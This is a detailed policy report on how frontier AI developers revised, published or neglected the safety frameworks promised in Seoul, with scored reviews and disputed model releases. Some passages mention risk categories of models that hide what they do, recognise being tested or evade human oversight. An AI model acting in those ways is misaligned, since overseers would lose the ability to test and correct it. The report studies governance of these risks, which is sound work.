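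On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

A company that rewrites its rules when a model reaches the highest threshold has a motive to make them easier to satisfy. It may also have just discovered that the old rules were inadequate, which is a good reason to change them.

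**Google DeepMind** issued Version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and Version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 has "critical" levels, which signal a risk of severe harm, and new "tracked" levels, which signal significant but lesser harm. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind must supplement its tests with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. For automated AI research and misalignment, this requirement covers risky internal uses as well as public releases.

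Google DeepMind, however, seems to treat a model's ability to hide what it is doing as a lesser warning sign in Version 3.1 than it did in Version 3.0 the previous autumn. METR's quotation from Version 3.0 describes critical levels for misalignment, meaning models that might pursue aims their developers don't share. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Version 3.1 lists the level for stealth and awareness of being tested as only a tracked one.

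The institute also accuses Google DeepMind of "backsliding" on pausing, though Google had a weaker commitment to retreat from than Anthropic because it had never firmly promised to pause. The institute found it unclear which body at the company could stop a deployment without its executives' agreement.

**Meta** published its second version, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 7 April 2026. The new version adds loss of control to the earlier list of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it now covers both examples that governments gave in Seoul.

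Meta also stopped relying only on its "uniquely enable" test to identify critical models. Under the new version, a model is also critical if continuing to develop it "could substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. The old test still applies to deployment. The new test sets a lower threshold for development, which is better because Meta can no longer discount a danger that a rival's model already poses.

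Meta uses test scores to assess cyber risk. A model that does badly on a set of simpler challenges counts as "moderate or lower" risk, while one that does well goes on to a harder set. Meta published no comparable scores for chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute includes Meta among the companies that weakened their pause pledges. Meta's threshold for development became broader, so the criticism probably concerns what Meta promises to do once a model has crossed it.

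Competition is the recurring reason for these retreats. The institute says some of the companies made pausing conditional on what their rivals do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would also support a pause. These positions all depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger or end a pause.

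The commitment in Paragraph IV doesn't depend on what other companies do, so a signatory that will stop only if others stop has replaced that commitment with a different one.

### The companies that still have no framework

The six companies that had published nothing by the deadline (Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI) were still missing from METR's list in December 2025. There is good evidence from 2026 only on Mistral and Zhipu, because the Future of Life Institute's index doesn't cover the other four.

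Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" as the status of its safety framework on the institute's questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had listed the framework the previous November as published, with implementation in progress, but that entry was almost certainly a mistake. Elsewhere in the same edition, the institute gave titles and dates for five companies' frameworks but none for Z.ai's.

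Z.ai's other answers suggest that it has some elements of a framework. It said it had a written policy of telling a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI, which has published a framework, answered that it had no written requirement to notify anyone. Z.ai also said it had rehearsed an emergency response within the past year and had tested rolling a model back to an earlier version. Its safety team has more than ten technical staff and works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's safeguards.

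If Z.ai has set a limit for unacceptable risk, it could publish it. It came closest to explaining why it hasn't when asked a different question, whether it had a plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. Z.ai replied that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and "many uncertainties" remained. Every company that did publish faced the same uncertainties, and some dealt with them by calling their thresholds provisional.

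Mistral did not answer the questionnaire, and the institute found no published framework. It found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down frontier risk and sometimes dismissed it. That may explain the missing framework, but it is an odd position for a company that signed a promise about those risks. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated could say so in a framework and describe what evidence would change its mind.

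Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI appear to have published neither a framework nor a reason for not having one. Short notice no longer excuses MiniMax and 01.AI. By December 2026 they had been signatories for 22 months, more than twice as long as the original sixteen companies had between the Seoul and Paris summits.

### China's own safety commitments

Some Chinese developers have also signed a separate set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published them in 2024 and updated the framework for them in July 2025. The signatories include Z.ai, which also signed in Seoul, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading developers that did not.

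The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The Chinese signatories promise instead to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", according to excerpts quoted by the Future of Life Institute. They also promise to manage risk throughout a system's life, test their infrastructure with simulated attacks, and protect training data from tampering. One commitment covers the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which could include weapons. Much of the rest concerns ordinary reliability in areas such as health care, education, finance and law.

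The passages the institute quotes contain no promise to stop developing a model and no deadline for a company to publish its own framework. A company is to clearly outline its processes for finding and reducing risks, but the passages apparently don't specify an audience. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have signed without publishing frameworks of their own.

The Chinese commitments can't replace the document that Z.ai owed by February 2025, but they do weaken the idea that Chinese companies ignored safety. Z.ai works under domestic rules and guidance that American companies don't face, and in its answers, it describes reporting to a regulator more readily than to the public. The institute's reviewers called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

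### When publication became a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies mitigations. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar requirements. For the developers these laws cover, the central promise made in Seoul is no longer voluntary, and a company that ignores its own framework now risks breaking the law, which it did not under the Seoul text.

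The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the chapter covers how companies assess, mitigate and report risks throughout a model's life.

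| Company | Position on the EU Code, mid-2026 | New or revised framework since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Policy versions 3.0 to 3.4, and a separate compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Version 3.1 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Versions of December 2025 and June 2026 |
| Meta | Declined to sign | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
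| Mistral AI | Signed | None published |
| Z.ai | No public position | None published |

The California law clearly led companies that already had a framework to publish new ones. xAI had published its voluntary version more than three months late. It published its next framework in December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and stated in it that the document complied with the law.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the best example of a company adding something new under legal pressure. In February 2025 Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. Its compliance framework has two, one for a model that gives meaningful assistance and one for a model that can carry out complete operations by itself. It also covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic uses roughly California's scale of harm in the compliance framework, but in its voluntary policy it reserves the term "catastrophic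 risk" for far more extreme events, such as threats to human existence. The compliance framework applies mainly to models that Anthropic releases to customers, so the voluntary policy still matters for what happens inside the company.

A legal duty to comply may also discourage precision, because a regulator can test a company against a published number much more easily than against a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. xAI dropped its last two numerical limits in June 2026, which would fit this explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it. xAI had kept both numbers in the version it wrote for California. And METR quotes the European Code, on which xAI based the later text, as asking for "measurable" risk tiers. xAI may have defined such tiers in unpublished documents.

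That possibility matters most for Mistral. In *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), SaferAI founder Siméon Campos said the Code had largely improved on his organisation's own proposals for managing risk. But signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing. Mistral may therefore have given European officials the kind of document it promised in Seoul. If so, the law got Mistral to write a framework when the voluntary promise had not, but giving it to officials does not fulfil the promise to publish it.

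## Scored reviews of the frameworks, 2025 to 2026

No company has come close to full marks in a scored review of its safety framework. In the most detailed review, by the non-profit SaferAI, Anthropic came first with 34% and the median score was 18%. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic's framework first, with a B-. The reviews differ more on the companies in the middle, especially Meta and Google DeepMind.

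### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. For each score, they published a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers its risk tolerance, thresholds and policy on halting, so this dimension is closest to the Seoul commitments. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and continued testing. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what the company tells outsiders.

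For each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 10% means its framework barely mentions the subject, and 50% means the framework covers it adequately but leaves important gaps. The steps are wider in the middle because the researchers thought fine distinctions there would be unreliable.

They then combined the scores using weights. For risk tolerance, Meta got 75% for describing its tolerance in words, 10% for attaching probabilities to it and 0% for stating it as a severity and a probability. The average of these, about 28%, counts for 80% of the risk-tolerance score. The other 20% depends on how a company chose its tolerance. Meta got 0% for that, so its risk-tolerance score was 22%.

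One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Everyone involved worked at SaferAI, so the review was internal. But outsiders can see which sentence each score rests on, which they could not do with the grades in The Midas Project's press release.

### The twelve scores

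| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | **34%** |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | **33%** |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | **24%** |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | **21%** |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | **20%** |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | **18%** |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | **18%** |
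| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | **16%** |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | **16%** |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | **11%** |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | **10%** |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | **8%** |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | **18%** |

The ranking depends a good deal on the governance scores. On the other three dimensions alone, OpenAI would lead with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. Anthropic did well on governance partly because an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its policy and a trust outside the board of directors receives the company's safety reports.

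The companies building the most capable models did not tend to score higher on governance. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median, while G42 came second.

### What the 54% ceiling means

Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median.

Two of the governance criteria, which carry equal weight, show how it works:

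| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| A committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 42.5% | 45% | 82.5% |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI scores above 45% on the pair of criteria, but a company with both Anthropic's risk officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would score 82.5%. The full calculation combines practices in the same way across all 65 criteria and all twelve companies.

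The researchers take the gap between 18% and 54% as a sign that companies could do much better now, because at least one competitor has already made each of the stronger commitments. This is most convincing for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, because a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without a scientific breakthrough.

The ceiling may overstate what a leading developer could realistically promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). They acknowledge that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. The ceiling also depends on how many frameworks exist, since a thirteenth could raise it but not lower it.

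Even the imaginary company would score 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a severity and a probability, and only 50% on its policy on halting development.

### The scores closest to the Seoul promises

**Risk tolerance.** Meta scored highest, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the others scored above 9%. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they expressed their tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability.

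These scores make compliance with the Seoul commitments look worse than it is, because the marking scheme heavily rewards numbers and the Seoul text requires none. A company that described its unacceptable outcomes perfectly, but only in words, would get about 27% for risk tolerance, plus up to 20 percentage points if it showed that it had chosen the tolerance well, for instance by consulting regulators. It could therefore keep its promise on thresholds and still score poorly.

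**Capability thresholds.** Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. The other four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic) got 25%. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is one of the few with a number. A model meets it by achieving an improvement like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

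Amazon's 25% is harder to defend. The researchers credit Amazon for requiring "material uplift", which they take as a sign that it knows thresholds should ideally be quantitative. Microsoft got 10%, although its "meaningful uplift" is just as vague.

**Standards for safeguards.** A company can also set a number for how well its safeguards must work, such as a rule that attackers may get past them less than 1% of the time. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard like this against misuse. The 0% for xAI seems too harsh, because its August 2025 framework limited how many restricted questions a model could answer. The researchers may have counted that limit as a danger threshold instead, but xAI scored only 10% for its danger thresholds.

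No company scored above 50% for its policy on halting when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got 50%, Google DeepMind and Naver got 10%, Cohere got 0%, and the other five got 25%.

For full marks, a company had to commit to pausing whenever it couldn't show that its safeguards met the required standard, explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and describe how it would withdraw a model already in use. These requirements go somewhat further than paragraph IV of the Seoul text. OpenAI lost marks for not covering withdrawal, Anthropic for weaker language about deployment, and Meta because its commitment applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" an attack.

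xAI's 50% is surprising. It wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which the researchers themselves call heavily hedged. Microsoft had promised more plainly to pause development and deployment, yet it got only 25% because it was vague about what would trigger a pause. A clearly stated trigger matters, but so does a firm promise to act on it, and xAI's "may" commits it to very little.

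**Loss of control.** The median score for safeguards against models that evade human oversight, a risk the governments gave as an example in Seoul, was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%. Most companies that discussed the problem described research they intended to do. That may be honest, since nobody yet knows how to solve it, but outsiders can't tell from a research plan whether a company will be ready in time.

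### Why Meta did well on outcomes and Google DeepMind did not

The widest gap between Meta and Google DeepMind was on describing a risk tolerance in words. Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve, and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

Meta started from its list of catastrophic outcomes, so readers can tell what it regards as unacceptable, even if they think the list is too short.

Google DeepMind based its thresholds, called critical capability levels, on what a model can do. It wrote that these levels corresponded to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it did not define "heightened" or "severe". For models that might pursue aims of their own, it openly acknowledged that its thresholds were exploratory and had no risk acceptance criteria, which left it with no stated limit on that risk.

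Google DeepMind did better on what happens after a model reaches a threshold. It tied its thresholds to security levels drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation, and gave reasons for each pairing. It got 50%, the best score of the twelve, for connecting its thresholds and safeguards to an account of how harm might happen. Meta got 25% on the same measure.

### Limits of the SaferAI study

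The study measures only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than that in practice. In an earlier round, SaferAI also used model cards and research papers, but it dropped them because large companies publish far more of both. This change makes the comparison fairer to small companies, though it excludes good work that the frameworks leave out.

The researchers also say that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. They give higher marks for detail, but a detailed safeguard may still fail. On some criteria, companies can earn marks for little more than tone. xAI got 50% for its leadership's attitude, the same score as Anthropic, after writing that it "seriously considers safety and security".

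No company in the industry has reached the standard of risk management required for full marks. SaferAI based the criteria on its own earlier proposals, which adapt practices from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Because the benchmark is aspirational, Anthropic's 34% does not measure how much of its Seoul promise it kept. The policy on halting is worth only about three points out of a hundred. A company that left out its halt condition would plainly breach the Seoul text, but it would lose fewer points than it would for weak internal audit, board oversight and whistleblowing rules.

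At least four of the twelve scored frameworks are versions published after February 2025, so the scores don't show what companies had published by then. The four are OpenAI's of April 2025, Anthropic's version 2.2, xAI's of August 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. Anthropic's third version came out while the researchers were finishing, too late to be scored, so its 34% score is for version 2.2, which still included a promise to pause on its own. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

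Some of the study's short company profiles also seem out of date, so the detailed scores are a safer guide. In Google DeepMind's profile, the researchers praise the company for naming three governance councils, but elsewhere they mark it down because the new version of its framework no longer names them.

SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It scored 90% on several governance criteria, including a dedicated risk committee, yearly external audits and anonymous reporting by staff. SaferAI recommends these measures, so a company that took its advice was likely to score well. Readers can check G42's scores against the quotations, and there is no sign that the researchers gave unsupported credit. But G42's rank is weaker evidence than the other companies' ranks, especially because it depends so heavily on governance.

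### Are low scores natural in a young field?

The researchers raise this defence themselves. Much like the Frontier Model Forum, they point out that older industries have had decades of practice. An early aircraft maker would probably have scored badly by the same standard.

The defence works better for risk analysis and evaluation than for some other scores, because even the peer ceiling there is only 39%. This suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do much of what the criteria require, so a company couldn't close the gap by copying its competitors.

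Eight of the twelve companies got 0% for an executive risk officer, and seven got 0% for internal audit. The youth of the field doesn't explain these scores very well, because other industries, such as banking, have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Some companies may have such people without mentioning them in the framework, in which case they could raise their scores by adding a paragraph about them.

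Nine companies also scored 0% on efforts to discover unknown risks before release. Methods already existed for open-ended testing, in which people look for dangers that nobody has listed. OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a workstream to find new categories of risk, but its current framework scores 0% on this criterion.

How much the low scores matter depends partly on a framework's purpose. Stelling and colleagues think the current frameworks serve better as tools for companies to develop their own methods than as promises outsiders can enforce. Flexible wording is reasonable in a working document that staff expect to revise. But the Seoul signatories promised to publish a document showing how they were meeting their commitments, so it seems fair to judge them mainly by what outsiders can verify.

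### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, whistleblowing and plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered.

Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall grade. On its scale, an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

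This method lets an expert mark a company down for a serious flaw that would barely affect its score under a fixed scheme. But the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects general agreement or a split between a B and a D.

The table shows the overall grades in three editions and the July 2026 grade for safety frameworks alone. It includes only companies that signed in Seoul.

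| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | D | F | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | Not graded | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI's latest grade as C+ in one passage, but its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Axios reports the grade as a C.

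Kulp (2025) noted in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the eight companies in the December 2025 edition got few grades above a C. The results were similar in July 2026, when no company got more than a C+ overall.

The overall grades are poor evidence of whether frameworks improved. In 2026 the institute added indicators for major incidents and military use, neither of which concerns a framework. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F that July, but its framework alone still got a D. The experts criticized xAI on many other grounds, including reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

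xAI got a D for its framework, only one grade above the D- that Z.ai got without having one. The institute says the experts gave Z.ai a little credit for its dedicated safety team, and gave companies without a framework some credit for signing safety commitments. It doesn't name those commitments. If they include the Seoul text, the credit is misplaced, because Z.ai and Mistral signed it and then failed to publish the frameworks they had promised. One expert dismissed such commitments as "generic".

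One of the ten indicators in the index's information-sharing domain covers adherence to the Seoul commitments, but that indicator has no published grade of its own.

### AI Lab Watch

On his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) tracks what companies are doing to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. In July 2025 his scorecard covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. He scored each company on the actions he thought it should take, so a framework was only part of the score.

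In the category for sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 0%. The planning category measured whether a company was preparing for dangerous abilities to arrive soon and for safety to be difficult. Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four companies 0%.

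Microsoft's scores show how much the choice of evidence can matter. SaferAI gave the company 75% for committing to report its risks publicly, among the best scores for that criterion, while Stein-Perlman gave it 0% for sharing information about risks. The two categories are not identical, but Microsoft could earn SaferAI's credit by promising to publish, whereas Stein-Perlman looked at what companies did.

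Announcing the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. When challenged on why the site then displayed the numbers so prominently, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. The scores are reasonable as a rough guide, but a difference of a few points between two companies probably means little.

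### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI rated Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute rated Google DeepMind higher, giving it a C for frameworks and Meta a C-, with a wider gap overall. Google DeepMind also led in both of the AI Lab Watch categories above.

The SaferAI result is almost a tie. Across identification, analysis and treatment the two companies have the same average, about 23%. Meta's lead comes entirely from governance, where it scored 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, both poor results. The individual criteria reveal much larger differences:

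| SaferAI criterion | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Describes in words what risk it won't accept | 75% | 10% |
| Will halt if safeguards fall short | 50% | 10% |
| Looks for new risks after release and plans for them | 63% | 10% |
| Sets measurable security standards for its thresholds | 0% | 50% |
| Explains why its safeguards match its thresholds | 25% | 50% |
| Has safeguards against loss of control | 8% | 22% |
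| Shares test results with those who need them | 25% | 50% |

Reviewers would favour Meta if they cared most about the limits and the promise to stop, and Google DeepMind if they cared most about safeguards. The Seoul text asks for both, but the safeguards have to keep risk within the limits, so Meta had the stronger case on the limits, which everything else depends on.

The reviews also graded different documents. SaferAI graded Google DeepMind's September 2025 version and Meta's original framework, which included the "uniquely enable" test. The institute issued its grades in July 2026, after both companies had published new versions in April. Its experts praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but found the company's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate and criticized undisclosed thresholds. Like SaferAI, they credited Google DeepMind for using RAND's security levels.

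Google DeepMind and Meta have quite different records outside their frameworks. The institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for risk assessment, which covers the tests a company actually runs. Risk assessment counts towards the institute's overall grade but doesn't affect SaferAI's scores. The Midas Project used a third approach, marking each component pass or fail. It failed Meta in February 2025 for missing part of the promise.

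None of these rankings is clearly wrong. SaferAI's individual scores are the most useful for the narrower question of what the companies had promised in writing, but its totals are much less useful.

### Where the reviews agree

SaferAI and the institute agree partly because the institute's own experts graded the frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute also took part of its record of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch. Similar findings are therefore not fully independent, but the experts were free to reach other conclusions, and readers can check several of the shared findings in the frameworks themselves.

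Both reviews rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks above those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and both find that thresholds rarely contain numbers. The institute's July 2026 edition describes this as a weakness persisting from earlier editions, so the revisions of 2025 and early 2026 had not fixed it.

The reviewers found a similar problem with who makes the final decisions. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can make decisions without it. The institute wants OpenAI to remove that power and criticises Meta for giving its board no power over deployment. SaferAI also gave both OpenAI and Naver 90% for board oversight because, on paper, OpenAI's board can reverse executives' decisions and Naver's board, or its risk committee, makes the final decisions.

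Independent checking was also rare. G42 promised yearly external audits, and Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to meet SaferAI's full standard for outside testing, under which testers could write up their findings without interference, and all scored 0% on it.

Both reviews also object to measuring risk relative to competitors, since companies could then lower their standards together. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum, cited by Stelling and colleagues, defends such clauses on the grounds that fixed thresholds could put a careful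 company at a disadvantage.

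## Whether companies followed the frameworks they published

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company follows its own safety framework. The clearest public allegation of a breach is that xAI violated the framework it adopted in August 2025 by releasing a coding model soon afterwards. Two better-known disputes, over xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were mostly about what the companies had told the public. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic, but they leave open whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

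### Why adherence is a separate test

Anyone can check whether a company published a framework, but to check whether the company followed it, they would need to know when staff ran the tests before a release, which version of the model they tested, who saw the results and what they decided. Suppose a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that crosses a threshold until its filters are strong enough. The public sees the release and perhaps a model card, but not how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities or whether anyone approved the filters before the company chose a launch date.

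In paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, the signatories promised to follow their commitments on managing risk. In paragraphs VII and VIII, they promised to provide some of the information that outsiders would need to check this, with exceptions, including one for sensitive commercial information. A company also has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its adherence, so a company that involves no outsiders could satisfy that clause by saying so.

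Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even within a company, senior managers, board members and employees on other projects can know little about how the responsible team applies the framework.

Vague wording makes the problem worse, because a company that wrote that it "may" pause development hasn't broken its word by carrying on.

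### Four disputed releases

The table shows which promise each complaint would concern if the critics have their facts right.

| Release | The company's own framework | The Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI), no model card at launch | No breach, because xAI had only a draft | Arguably paragraph VII |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | Breach | Probably paragraphs IV and VI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), late and incomplete reporting | No breach alleged | Paragraph VIII |
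| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), no safety report | No breach alleged | A breach only if GPT-4.1 was a frontier model |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI had problems too but "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before a release and document the findings, and that xAI did not. Futurism reported that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous abilities.

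Marks and Hendrycks could both be partly right, since xAI may have run tests and published nothing about them. It would then have kept its promise in paragraph I to assess the model before deployment, but the public would have no way to know. Publishing nothing fits poorly with paragraph VII, on openness, and with the list of existing practices the companies affirmed in Seoul, which includes publicly reporting what a model can and can't do. But the Seoul text doesn't mention model cards or set a date for reporting on each model, so a breach is arguable at best.

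The case that xAI broke its own framework is even weaker, because its February draft did not apply to Grok 4 and the limits in it were only examples. Scores above those limits on the hacking tests would still be a reason to ask what safeguards xAI had added, and a model card should include that information.

The charge over Grok Code Fast 1 is more serious, because xAI had by then adopted a framework that covered current models. According to The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), company documents showed that the release violated this framework. Zach Stein-Perlman's website, AI Lab Watch, had spotted the violation first, and he accused xAI of trying to violate the framework "quietly".

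The breach probably concerns one of the framework's two numerical limits, on answering restricted questions and on lying under pressure, because a published score above a published limit is almost the only violation an outsider can find in a company's documents. xAI could argue that a coding model raises few of the dangers the limits were meant to address. That would be a fair reason to set different limits for coding models, but xAI should have written them into the framework before the release.

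xAI was exposed to this charge because it had committed itself to something definite, so the lack of similar charges against signatories with vaguer frameworks is weak evidence that they complied.

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 the week the story appeared. Under that law, a company can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law took effect too late to cover this release.

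### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, it published a model card with a brief section on safety tests 22 days later, and added a 17-page document with specific results on 28 April. Google concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

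On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter had 60 signatories according to press reports and 63 according to the group's web page, including MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, citing paragraph VIII. They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to say for each release which governments and other outside parties had tested the model and when.

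Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had defended the release in April, telling TechCrunch that it was "experimental". She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product. But days before she spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. The parliamentarians were right that this was deployment in any ordinary sense.

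Google answered the letter more directly. A spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told TIME that the outsiders included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It acknowledged that it had given the institute access only after the release.

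PauseAI alleged in a background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that Google had broken the "spirit" of paragraph I and "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII.

The charge that Google broke paragraph I is weak. That paragraph calls for assessing risks before deployment, with outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had tested the model before deployment, and a late report is not evidence that it hadn't. Google also did not promise in Seoul that the British institute would test every model before release.

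The charge about paragraph VIII is much stronger. Reporters asked Google in April whether the institute had taken part, and Google would not say. It gave a clear answer only in August, five months after the release, when it supplied most of the missing information through a journalist. A company that won't say whether a government has tested its best model is not explaining how governments are involved. On a fair reading, Google was in breach until August, although it could object that paragraph VIII has no deadline and that one general explanation of how it works with outsiders might be enough.

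The campaigners did not accuse Google of breaking its Frontier Safety Framework, and Google may have followed every step of it. Their complaint about lateness better fits a different promise. Fortune (2025) had reported in April that Google pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports for major releases more powerful than the current best models.

In July a parliamentarian had already asked the British government what assessment it had made of Google's compliance over this model (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). The minister, Feryal Clark, replied much as she did that month about the signatories in general, saying that the government expected them to stand by their agreements.

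OpenAI was as slow as Google, taking 22 days to publish a safety report for its deep research tool, and Nolan described Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

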